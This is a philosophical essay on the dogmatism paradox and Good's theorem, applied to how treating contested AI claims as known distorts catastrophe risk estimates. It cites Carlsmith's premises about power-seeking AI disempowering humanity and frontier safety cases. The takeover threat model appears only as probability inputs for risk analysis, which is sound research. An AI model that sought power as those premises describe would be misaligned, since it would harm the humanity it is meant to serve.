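The idea behind Good's proof is that Omar could have the inspection and cross regardless of the result, which would be worth the same 4.5 as before. Choosing the best option after each result is on average at least as good as making the same choice after every result, and it is better if some result makes a different choice best.

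The proof assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't itself make the person worse off or change the facts they are investigating, and that they will update correctly and then choose the option with the highest expected value. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false without restrictions. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to people who update on uncertain evidence by Jeffrey's rule.

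Beddor uses Good's theorem to explain why it is usually irrational to avoid counter-evidence, and thinks the exceptions support this explanation. One exception is a person who stays off BuzzFeed because they know they give too much weight to anything they read there. Another is a person who cares especially about the worst possible outcome, if Lara Buchak is right that this attitude to risk can be rational. Kripke also accepted that avoiding evidence is sometimes rational.

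This reasoning also applies outside practical decisions. Beddor describes Rene, who enjoys reading about obscure subjects in the library and will never use what she learns. It still seems irrational for her to leave the next book on the shelf just to protect what she knows. In 1997 Graham Oddie proved a version of Good's theorem in which the aim is accurate credences. If Rene's credence is 0.95, her expected squared-error penalty is 0.0475. If the book were as informative as Omar's inspection, reading it would reduce this to about 0.036.

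### When what one knows has probability 1

Suppose instead that Omar knows from an engineer's report that the bridge will hold. By E=K, h then has probability 1 and crossing is worth 10. If Omar updates by ordinary conditionalization, h will still have probability 1 after an unfavourable result. He will cross anyway, so the inspection is worth nothing to him.

If counter-evidence can destroy knowledge, the inspection is worse than worthless. Suppose an unfavourable result would destroy Omar's knowledge, and the rest of his evidence gives h its earlier probability of 0.95. After that result, h would have a probability of 0.68, and he would go round. On his present evidence the bridge is certain to hold, so there is a 10% chance that the inspection will mislead him in this way. Having it is worth

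0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9,

which is 1 less than crossing without it. By this calculation, he should pay anything up to 1 to avoid a free inspection. Supporters of E=K therefore can't use Good's theorem against the dogmatist. Their own probabilities seem to recommend avoiding the evidence.

Beddor sees the same danger for a traveller who knows that her flight leaves from gate G30 and wonders whether to glance at the departures board. If she considers only possibilities in which the flight is at G30, looking can only confirm what she knows or lead her to the wrong gate, so she shouldn't look. Beddor answers that the traveller isn't certain of the gate and should also consider the possibility that she is wrong. This requires rejecting Weatherson's rule that people may leave out possibilities they know don't obtain. It also means that what the traveller knows has a probability below 1, which E=K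 rules out.

On a stakes-sensitive theory of evidence, Omar might lose h from his evidence as soon as someone offers him the inspection, and Good's theorem would then apply. Salow objects that such theories make people lose knowledge far too easily. Even a small chance that *The Guardian* is wrong may affect whether Jack prefers to check another paper, so he could stop knowing the result just because he had the opportunity to check it.

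### The toxin puzzle

Beddor has a separate argument against deciding in advance to ignore evidence, based on a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would arrive in the morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to get it. But you know that by the afternoon, whether or not you have the money, you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Many philosophers conclude that you can't rationally form the intention.

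Beddor draws the general lesson that it is irrational to intend to do something if you are in a position to know that doing it will be irrational. One possible explanation is that to intend something is to commit yourself to doing it for reasons you will have at the time. Another is that you can't intend to do something without believing there is some chance you will, and if you know you will be rational tomorrow, you know you won't drink.

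The principle has to hold even when the irrational act would have good results, since the dogmatist thinks ignoring evidence has good results. Beddor therefore changes the story so that the billionaire will pay you for actually drinking the toxin, but will first erase your memory of the offer. Tomorrow you will find a vial of poison on your doorstep and not know that drinking it would make you rich. Beddor thinks you still can't rationally intend to drink it, because tomorrow you won't have the reason you have now.

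Jack is in a similar position. He can work out in advance that if *The Times* reports a defeat, ignoring the report will be irrational. So he can't rationally intend to ignore it, even though he knows that ignoring it would keep him right about the match.

Supporters of E=K can accept this argument. On their view, the report would destroy Jack's knowledge and lower the probability of a win to 0.5, so he would be irrational to stay certain of it. Even if Lasonen-Aarnio is right that a stubborn Jack might go on knowing the result, the argument may still work, because she thinks he would be unreasonable to ignore the report.

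But the argument doesn't cover the pill. Someone who takes it is arranging today that later evidence won't affect them, not planning to respond to that evidence irrationally. Beddor accepts that intending to drink the toxin is importantly different from intending to visit a hypnotist who will make you drink it. The argument also doesn't apply to leaving the paper unread, for which Beddor relies on Good's theorem. A supporter of E=K needs some other reason for Jack to read *The Times*.

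### Why Jack should expect no trouble from *The Times*

Salow tries to give an answer that works whether or not known propositions have probability 1. The argument is mainly about justified belief, and Salow brings in knowledge later.

The dogmatist needs a principle that connects Jack's beliefs with his choice. One candidate is that people should choose an option if they justifiably believe it would turn out better. On this principle, Jack shouldn't read *The Times* if he justifiably believes both that United won and that the paper contains strong evidence that they didn't. But he can't justifiably believe both, because believing that the paper contains such evidence would already undermine his belief that United won.

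The dogmatist does better with a principle Salow calls Weak Dominance. Under this principle, people should choose an option if they justifiably believe that it would be at least as good as the alternative and that it might be better. In this sense, a person believes that something might be true if they believe it or suspend judgement about it. Suppose Jack thinks that *The Times* might report a defeat. A report of a win would leave his true belief as it was, while a report of a defeat would make him give it up. Not reading the paper is then at least as good as reading it, and might be better.

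But if Preservation is true, Jack shouldn't think he might find evidence strong enough to make him give up his belief. Suppose he thinks some proposition q might become part of his evidence. Evidence is true, so he must think q might be true, and therefore he can't believe anything inconsistent with it. By Preservation, discovering q would leave all his beliefs justified, including his belief that United won, so q isn't strong enough to make him give up that belief.

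This fits the newspaper case well. After reading *The Guardian*, Jack believes that *The Times* reports a win too. He is wrong about this, but he has no reason to think so. He may suspect that some less reliable paper has got the result wrong, but its report wouldn't change his mind. Salow thinks the dogmatist is underconfident rather than overconfident, like a schoolyard bully who is not self-assured enough at heart. If Jack really stood by his belief that United won, he would expect *The Times* to agree and would see no need to avoid it.

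### When Preservation fails

Salow also considers what follows if Preservation is false. Suppose Priya lifts a suitcase and it feels like about 15 kg. She knows roughly how good her estimates are, so she believes that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg, and nothing more precise. She then learns that it weighs more than 17.5 kg. This is consistent with everything she believed, but she should no longer be sure that it weighs less than 18 kg, because if her estimate was off by more than 2.5 kg, it may well have been off by more than 3 kg.

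In another of Salow's examples, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Suppose we believe that this took fewer than 12 tosses, but allow that it might have taken eight. The probability of 12 or more tosses is 1/2,048. If we learn that there were at least eight, it rises to 1/16. We can then hardly go on believing that there were fewer than 12, even though what we learned was consistent with everything we believed.

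In such cases, Weak Dominance does lead to dogmatism. Suppose a friend offers to tell Priya whether the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. If it doesn't, she will keep believing that it weighs less than 18 kg. If it does, she will give up that belief, which she now takes to be true. So refusing the offer seems at least as good as accepting it, and might be better.

Salow replaces Weak Dominance with Conditional Dominance, under which people should choose an option if they justifiably believe that it would be better *if the two options aren't equally good*. The friend's answer will make a difference to Priya only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. Supposing that it does weigh more than that, she doesn't believe that it weighs less than 18 kg. So she doesn't believe, on that supposition, that keeping her belief would be better, and the principle gives her no reason to refuse the offer.

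Conditional Dominance also has some independent support. Someone who is sure that David Hume died before 1800 may believe that a bet paying $100 if he did is worth exactly $100. They should still take the $100 over the bet, because the two differ only if Hume didn't die before 1800, in which case the bet doesn't pay. The principle also explains why Anisa should choose the sentence about two plus two over the one about Agincourt, even if both have probability 1. But under the same principle, someone who knows that it is 9:55 should take the deadly bet on the computer clock, because taking it and refusing it always have different outcomes and they believe that taking it would leave them a penny better off.

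It is also not obvious that people should look at evidence, even if they have no reason to avoid it. If Priya's friend were going to tell her the exact weight, Conditional Dominance would recommend listening, because the answer could make a difference only by replacing a false belief with a true one. If the evidence would instead leave her unsure, the principle recommends neither option. Salow replies that everyone needs an account of how to choose without a firm belief about which option will turn out better, as when people bet on the horse most likely to win. That account should also explain why being unsure is a better bet than believing something that might well be false.

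### Applying this to knowledge

For a supporter of E=K, the important case is the one where decisions depend on knowledge rather than justified belief. Preservation isn't plausible for knowledge. By E=K, everything a person knows or learns is true, so whatever they learn is consistent with what they already know. If Preservation held for knowledge, learning something could therefore never destroy knowledge, and the red draws from Fred's bag couldn't destroy his knowledge that a black ball went in.

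Jack's expectation that *The Times* agrees with *The Guardian* also helps less here. He believes that *The Times* reports a win, but he doesn't know this, because the belief is false. So, for all Jack knows, he will lose a true belief by reading it. Suppose the rule is that people should choose an option if they know that it is at least as good as the alternative and, for all they know, it is better. Then Jack should not read *The Times*.

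Salow argues that the rule is implausible on other grounds. Suppose you have separate reports that Chelsea and Everton won their latest matches. The Everton report is right, so you know that Everton won. The Chelsea report is wrong, but your evidence for a Chelsea win is slightly stronger because Chelsea win more often. Under the rule, you must bet on Everton rather than Chelsea. Someone who thinks that decisions should depend on knowledge might accept this result.

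A supporter of E=K can avoid this dispute by using a version of Conditional Dominance for knowledge. If reading *The Times* would make a difference, that is because the paper reports a defeat. On that supposition, Jack doesn't know that United won, so he doesn't know that leaving the paper unread would be better.

The dogmatist's argument would succeed after all if "on that supposition" referred to conditional probability on Jack's present evidence. That evidence includes the win, so the probability of a win given that *The Times* reports a defeat is 1. Salow instead holds that a person is entitled to believe something on a supposition only if they could go on believing it after discovering that the supposition was true and discovering nothing else relevant. The last condition rules out odd cases, such as your belief that if your sister is a master spy, you will never find out. Discovering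 that she is a spy would also show you that you had found out.

For Jack, this test gives a probability of 0.5, the value he would get by recomputing after he lost his knowledge. It also correctly advises Omar to have the inspection, as Good's theorem did when h had a probability of 0.95. The inspection will change his choice only if the result is unfavourable. On that supposition, h has a probability of 0.68, crossing is worth about −25 and going round is worth 0.

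This seems to be the best answer available to a supporter of E=K, but it makes Omar's decision depend on a probability relative to evidence that he doesn't have and, on his present evidence, probably won't get. Someone who accepts this answer can still say that h has probability 1, but can't say that Omar should always choose the option with the highest expected value on his present evidence.

### In defence of a closed mind

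Some philosophers accept at least part of the dogmatist's conclusion. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl argues that people often shouldn't engage open-mindedly with arguments against what they know. Fantl counts you as open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to lose confidence in your belief if, after spending significant time on the argument, you find every step compelling and can't find a flaw.

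People can clearly sometimes still know something when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it. Hardly anyone stops knowing that 1 is not 0 because they can't find the mistake in a trick proof, or comes to believe that a rabbit appeared from nowhere because they can't explain a conjuring trick. Fantl thinks the same can be true of arguments about politics, religion and science, especially for amateurs. Someone who knows little about statistics might miss the flaw in even a very bad statistical argument, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

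Suppose an amateur and a statistician each have odds of 99 to 1 on some claim, and then study a statistical argument against it. If the claim is false, each has a 0.9 probability of finding no flaw in the argument. If the claim is true, that probability is 0.8 for the amateur and 0.05 for the statistician. When neither finds a flaw, the amateur's odds fall to 88 to 1 (a probability of about 0.99) and the statistician's fall to 5.5 to 1 (about 0.85). The amateur has good reason to stay confident because their failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence against the claim. This doesn't mean that they can disregard evidence just because it conflicts with something they know.

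Fantl goes further, on the principle that people should do whatever their knowledge gives them decisive reason to do. If someone knows that an argument is misleading, they have decisive reason not to let it reduce their confidence, and so shouldn't be open-minded towards it. Fantl adds that in some cases any closed-minded engagement with the argument would be insincere, disrespectful or ineffective, so they shouldn't engage with it at all. This reasoning is convincing for the trick proof, since people who fail to find the mistake would still know that 1 is not 0, but less so where failing to find a flaw would destroy their knowledge. In those cases it is better to ask, as Salow does, what one would believe on the supposition that the evidence makes a difference.

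*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends the more general conclusion that if someone only wants to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones, it isn't irrational for them to ignore evidence against what they know. The paper distinguishes what a person should do given the facts from what they should do given their information. Given the facts, a gravely ill woman should drink from a cup that contains a cure, even if she has no idea what is in it. In the same sense, anyone with a true belief should ignore evidence against it, whether or not they know it to be true. This may be correct, but nobody could use it to decide which evidence to ignore.

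The paper illustrates the second sense with airport security. If a guard knows that a passenger, Ortcutt, is carrying nothing dangerous, the guard knows there is no need to screen him. Insisting on screening him would mean valuing the rule for its own sake. But suppose the guard knows this only because a reliable colleague said so. Screening Ortcutt will make a difference only if the machine seems to show a weapon, and in that case the guard would no longer know that Ortcutt was harmless. The guard has good reason to screen him, even though the screening will turn out to have been unnecessary.

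### Revising the idea of belief, or adopting a policy

Rachel Fraser thinks we need a new account of belief to solve the puzzles that Harman's reply can't. According to the abstract in Daily Nous' *Fraser Wins Sanders Epistemology Prize*, Fraser's "The Will in Belief" adds a particularly severe puzzle to two that philosophers had already noticed. Fraser calls them revenge puzzles because they could undermine Harman's reply even to the original paradox. To solve them, Fraser proposes that belief involves the will. This is a large change to the ordinary view that belief is a response to evidence, and if Salow's answer works, we don't need it to solve the puzzle about avoiding evidence.

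In "The Paradox of Dogmatism as a Regulative Epistemic Problem" (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2026), Veber instead treats the paradox as a question for regulative epistemology, the search for principles to guide people's inquiries. The proposed policy is to follow the argument wherever it leads.

A policy has to work for people who can't always tell whether they know something. Suppose 1,000 drivers each think they know that their bridge will hold. It will for 950 of them, who do know this, but not for the other 50. The table shows what happens if they all cross without an inspection, and what happens if they all get an inspection like Omar's and follow its result.

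| Group | Total if all cross without an inspection | Total if all follow an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 950 drivers who know | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| 50 drivers who are mistaken | −5,000 | −500 |
| all 1,000 | 4,500 | 8,050 |

Drivers who know the bridge will hold lose an average of 1 each from the inspections, which is exactly what Omar stood to lose when h had probability 1. The inspections save the mistaken drivers an average of 90 each. The rule "Skip the inspection if you know the bridge will hold" would do better still if only the 950 drivers who know applied it. But all 1,000 think it applies to them, so in practice it would produce the total of 4,500.

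This is a good reason to prefer a policy like Veber's, but the policy needs limits. An amateur who accepted every step of the trick proof would believe that 1 equals 0. People need to be able to reject an argument without finding its flaw when it is much more likely that they have missed a mistake than that the conclusion is true.

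## What happens to a risk estimate when a contested AI claim is treated as known

A driver who treats "the bridge will hold" as known leaves the possibility of a collapse out of the calculation. Someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe can likewise leave out the possibility that a claim about future AI capabilities is false, by treating the claim as known. Informed people contest many such claims.

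This example and its numbers are invented. Let C be the claim that current AI methods will stall well short of automating research. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 1% if C is true and 15% if C is false. The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by the probabilities that C is true and that C is false.

Ines treats C as known. She gives it probability 1, so her estimate is 1%. Ravi agrees with her about everything else but gives C a probability of 0.9:

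0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%.

Someone who gave C a probability of 0.5 would get 8%.

Real risk estimates can also depend mostly on what happens if AI progress doesn't stall. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, but worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Treating it as known that such superintelligence won't arise would remove the main source of risk in Hubinger's estimate.

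Now suppose some evidence arrives that is twenty times likelier if C is false, and that it bears on the risk only through C. Ravi's odds on C fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 20, which is a probability of about 0.31. His estimate rises to

0.31 × 1% + 0.69 × 15% = 10.7%.

Ines's estimate stays at 1% because ordinary conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1. The table shows the results for other starting points, and for evidence that favours C just as strongly.

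| Starting probability of C | Estimate at the start | After evidence 20 times likelier if C is false | After evidence 20 times likelier if C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 13.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Someone who starts at 0.99 gets almost the same estimate as Ines at first. But a second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise their estimate from 3.4% to 12.2%, while Ines's would still be 1%.

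### Why the two mistakes differ in size

Treating "C is false" as known gives an estimate of 15%, while giving it a probability of 0.9 gives 13.6%. The difference is 1.4 percentage points, the same as the difference between Ines's and Ravi's estimates. But Ravi's 2.4% is 2.4 times Ines's 1%, while 15% is only about 1.1 times 13.6%.

This is because most of Ravi's 2.4% comes from the case he thinks unlikely. The 0.1 chance that C is false contributes 1.5 percentage points, which Ines leaves out. In the 13.6% estimate, the 0.1 chance that C is true contributes only 0.1 of a point, so leaving it out barely changes the estimate.

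Wrongly ruling out a 0.1 chance of the low-risk case can multiply a risk estimate by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, but wrongly ruling out a 0.1 chance of the high-risk case can shrink it by any factor. For example, if the risk given C were 0.01% instead of 1%, Ravi's estimate would be about 1.5%, roughly 150 times Ines's.

Whether the proportion matters depends on how people use the estimate. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk. It would remove 0.5 points on Ines's estimate of 1% and 1.2 points on Ravi's estimate of 2.4%. For the people at 15% and 13.6%, it would remove 7.5 and 6.8 points. Each pair differs by 0.7 points, which makes the same difference to anyone who multiplies the risk by a fixed loss. But if a government allowed only projects with a risk below 2%, it would approve the project on Ines's estimate and reject it on Ravi's. It would reject the project at either 13.6%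 or 15%.

Treating "C is false" as known can also distort the estimate. Suppose new evidence arrives that is twenty times as likely if C is true as if it is false. The 13.6% estimate falls to 5.3%, but the estimate that treated "C is false" as known stays at 15%, nearly three times as high as it should be.

### Known, unknown and false claims

Ines's 1% may be correct. If she knows C, then by E=K, C is part of her evidence, and her evidential probability of a catastrophe is 1%. Ravi's doubts don't change that, although they may give her a reason to check whether she knows C.

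But C might be true without her knowing it. She may believe it because of a chart that someone drew from the wrong data, or, like Lottie with her lottery ticket, she may have only good odds of being right. C is then not part of her evidence. If the rest of her evidence gives C a probability of 0.9, the evidential probability of a catastrophe is 2.4%. Her 1% is the correct probability of a catastrophe *on the assumption that C is true*, but it is not the evidential probability.

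If C is false, it was never part of her evidence, however certain she felt, so 1% is again only a probability on an assumption. *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false* argues that such cases of misplaced certainty don't require us to accept false evidence. It may still help to have a name for whatever people use in their calculations, true or not. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) describes Williamson as now using "data" for something like evidence that needn't be true.

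The distinction affects how Ines should correct her estimate when the evidence against C arrives.

| Situation | Evidential probability of catastrophe before the new evidence | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ines knows C and goes on knowing it | 1% | 1% |
| Ines knows C, but the new evidence destroys her knowledge | 1% | 10.7% |
| C is true, but Ines never knew it | 2.4% | 10.7% |
| C is false | 2.4% | 10.7% |

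In the second row, Ines has lost evidence. Her old estimate was right for the evidence she had then, so she needs only a new one. In the last two rows, her old estimate was wrong, so she should also tell anyone who relied on it.

Like the zoo visitor with the painted mule, Ines may not be able to tell which row describes her, because her confidence and her arithmetic could be the same in every row. If she publishes "1%, assuming C", her estimate is accurate whether or not she knows C, but a plain "1%" is accurate as an evidential probability only if she knows C.

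### Whether disputed claims can be evidence

One objection is that people can dispute almost anything. If we treat no disputed claim as known, we may have too little evidence left to estimate a risk.

Williamson raised a similar worry about philosophy. He criticized a principle he called Evidence Neutrality, which holds that a community of inquirers can always, in principle, come to agree on whether a given proposition is evidence (Cloos 2009, *Williamson on Evidence Neutrality*). *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (Williamson 2004) describes evidence that people can identify without any problem as an impossible ideal. Some sceptics question so much that they and their opponents share too few claims to settle anything.

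Weatherson (2009), in *Evidence Neutrality*, quotes David Lewis making this point about logicians who think that some contradictions are true. Lewis declined to argue against them because they had left him no undisputed premises to argue from. Weatherson agrees that evidence can be good without persuading one's opponents, since they can be mistaken about what the evidence is. So Ines may have C as evidence even if Ravi will never accept it.

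This answers the view that a dispute automatically removes a claim from the evidence, but it doesn't show that Ines should publish only the 1%. Readers who doubt C can't use that figure or work out their own from it. If she publishes both the 1% and the 15%, they can calculate their own estimate using whatever probability they give C.

Cloos suggests a version of Evidence Neutrality that fits this approach. It requires inquirers to agree on whether a proposition is relevant to a hypothesis, but they needn't agree that the proposition is true. Ines and Ravi disagree about C but agree on how much difference it makes. In one of Cloos's examples, two scientists disagree about relevance instead. They agree that global warming is happening, but only one thinks this supports the claim that carbon dioxide emissions cause it. Two people could likewise agree that AI progress will stall but disagree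 about the remaining risk, perhaps because one worries more about what people could do with existing systems.

Giving C a probability below 1 also discards much less than the objection suggests. Ravi keeps all the experiments and arguments that support C, and they are the reason he gives it 0.9 and not 0.5. He just can't ignore the case in which C is false. He still has to treat something as known, such as the results of the experiments, and somebody could dispute those too. But he can treat a claim as known if nobody who has looked into it doubts it, or if dropping it would barely change the estimate.

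Expert disagreement can destroy knowledge. Suppose Ines believes C only because one forecaster told her so, and then an equally reliable forecaster tells her the opposite. She is in the same position as Jack with his two newspapers. If C had a probability of 0.5 before she heard from either forecaster, its probability is 0.5 again, and her estimate should be 8%.

Disagreement matters less if she has evidence that the second forecaster lacks, such as the results of an experiment. His opinion may then leave her knowledge intact. The hardest case is when both have studied the same evidence equally carefully. Some philosophers think each should then move towards the other, while others think that whoever reasoned correctly may stand firm.

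Even if standing firm is sometimes right, only truths can be known, so at most one side of a dispute over C can know the answer. If informed people divide evenly and Ines has no independent reason to think her side judges such questions better, she has at best an even chance of being on the side that knows. She might still know C, as in Williamson's cases of improbable knowing, but this would be a poor basis for asking others to rely on a 1% estimate.

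### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a similar point about whole arguments. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this is really the probability of a catastrophe *given that the report's argument is sound*. If X is "the catastrophe occurs" and A is "the argument is sound", then

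P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

A report that gives only the first of these four numbers treats A as known.

In the example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of occurring. Together these give a probability of one in a million, so the overall probability is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did occur, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one in a billion event.

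One in a thousand seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that a careful argument is flawed, and perhaps an optimistic one. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated the risk that it would produce a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. They put it below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far larger than the risk it was supposed to measure.

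The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that planets and stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind, but Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed anything else, since observers exist only where planets survive. By then the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, so this particular flaw had done no harm.

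Ord and colleagues stress that their correction matters mainly for very low estimates. A small chance of a flaw might raise an estimate of around 10% only to 10.001%. Similarly, if Ines allowed a one in a thousand chance that C is false, her estimate would rise from 1% to just 1.014%. It would rise to 2.4% only if she allowed a one in ten chance, which is much higher than the chance Ord and colleagues assume for a flaw in a careful scientific argument. So their method matters most for AI when someone says the risk is negligible, or when the argument depends on a claim that could quite easily be false.

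They also note that the effect reverses for very high estimates, because doubt about an argument for near-certain catastrophe usually lowers the probability. If an argument implies a risk of 99% but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if the argument were flawed, the overall risk is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 81%.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin used what he knew about heat to estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody had yet discovered that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth, so he couldn't have listed its absence as an assumption. People who estimate AI risk may be relying on similar assumptions that they don't know about, and should leave some probability for that possibility even after they have dealt with every dispute they can identify.

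A second argument can make an estimate depend less on a disputed claim, provided the argument could be sound even if the first one isn't. Suppose Ravi finds another reason, independent of C, to put the risk at 1%, and it has a 0.8 chance of being correct. The risk is then 15% only if C is false and the new argument also fails. That has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so his estimate falls from 2.4% to about 1.3%.

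### Fixing one of Carlsmith's premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave probabilities for six premises about what happens by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and would make plans with a good understanding of how power would help them. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the probability that every premise is true, about 5%. The last column shows how this probability would change if someone treated a single premise as known and left the others unchanged.

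| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Total with this premise at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
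| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Treating any one premise as false reduces the total to 0, the largest proportional drop possible, while treating a likely premise as true raises the total slightly. Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 0.1 and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers. The total is 0.8%, and rounding the 0.1 down to 0 eliminates it. If they give the premise 0.9 instead, the total is 7.1%, and rounding up to 1 raises it only to 7.9%.

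A total of 0 doesn't mean that AI poses no risk. Carlsmith points out that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false, for instance if people built dangerous systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. Someone who gives a premise a probability of 0 would still need to estimate how much of that addition remains.

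Fixing a premise at 1 can require changing other estimates too. Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine properly what else they would believe if the earlier premises were true. For example, the 40% for the third premise partly reflects the thought that researchers have 50 years to learn how to build safe systems. Someone who learned that dangerous systems would be possible within five years would have to reconsider that 40% as well as set the first premise to 1.

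Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change gave no new breakdown. Modest revisions would be enough, since raising the first premise to 85% and the third and fifth to 50% takes the total from 5% to 10.5%. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology will destroy humanity's future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier totals.

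The original report is still a good model of how to handle a disputed claim. Carlsmith encouraged readers who expected faster or slower AI progress to replace the 65% with their own number. They can do this because the report gives the other five numbers separately.

### Assumptions in recent risk models

Some newer work explicitly distinguishes assumptions from estimates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development. It takes one input, a 75% probability of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper describes its inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of the actual risk, and also reports results for a 25% probability. A reader who rejects the 75% can therefore see which conclusions depend on it.

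*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential outcomes into those that involve a particular catastrophe and those that happen without it, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. The paper allows an analyst to leave out the second group only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Ines makes the same assumption about the case in which C is false, though she may not have noticed it.

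The paper also recommends comparing the pathways behind two assessments before comparing their final probabilities. Suppose two people both put the risk at 8%, one because they give C a probability of 0.5 and the other because they think the risk is 8% whether or not C is true. The evidence against C would raise the first person's estimate to 14.3% and leave the second person's at 8%.

Treating many fairly probable claims as known can distort a risk estimate more than treating one doubtful claim as known. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This part had seven components, and reaching 95% confidence in its overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each. If the components are independent and each has a probability of 95%, the probability that all seven are true is only about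 70%. An analyst who rounded each probability up to 1 would ignore the roughly 30% chance that at least one component was false.

Components often aren't independent, though. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models assume independence without much justification. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Dropping one assumption may therefore make another less probable.

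### A checklist

Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each number in a model, the evidence for those assumptions, and how confident people are in them. An estimator can do this for contested claims in three steps.

The first step is to list what the estimate treats as known, including claims with no number attached, since these are the easiest to miss. For each claim, the estimator should note the evidence for it and who disputes it. It also helps to ask someone who wants to find a flaw to look for claims missing from the list, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends.

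**2. An analyst should report the estimate with and without each disputed item.** "Without" means giving the claim the probability that the rest of the evidence supports, not assuming that it is false. Suppose Ines also treats S as known, where S is the claim that developers will withdraw any model that fails its safety tests. The rest of her evidence gives S a probability of 0.8, S is independent of C, and the risk doubles if S is false.

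| Treated as known | Estimate |
|---|---|
| C and S | 1% |
| S only | 2.4% |
| C only | 1.2% |
| neither | 2.9% |

The table shows that C matters much more than S. Dropping C adds 1.4 points and dropping S adds 0.2. The last row is necessary because dropping both adds 1.9, more than the sum of the separate effects. Ten disputed items would have 1,024 combinations, so it is more practical to drop each item separately and then all of them together.

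**3. Ines can say in advance what would remove each item.** Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed timetable isn't enough. Ines might write that she will stop treating C as known if, within two years, an AI system working alone invents a training method as good as the best one human researchers publish in that time. She should also write down how likely she thinks this is, say 40% if C is false and 2% if C is true.

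If it happens, she has evidence that is twenty times likelier if C is false. She then goes back to the 0.9 that the rest of her evidence gave C and updates from there, and her estimate becomes 10.7%. If the two years pass without such a method, that is weak evidence for C. The probability of C rises from 0.9 to about 0.94, and the estimate falls from 2.4% to 1.9%.

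## How contested claims about AI scaling and limits have fared

People have made claims like Ines's C for years, and others have claimed that AI would soon outdo people at some job. We can now check some of these claims. Any that turned out false were never part of anyone's evidence. People may still have been guessing when they made the claims that came true, so their grounds and how firmly they spoke also matter.

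### The wall and the radiologists

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is the method behind today's AI systems. The unhedged title could mean either that progress was about to stall or that making models bigger would never by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn as well as people can. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI".

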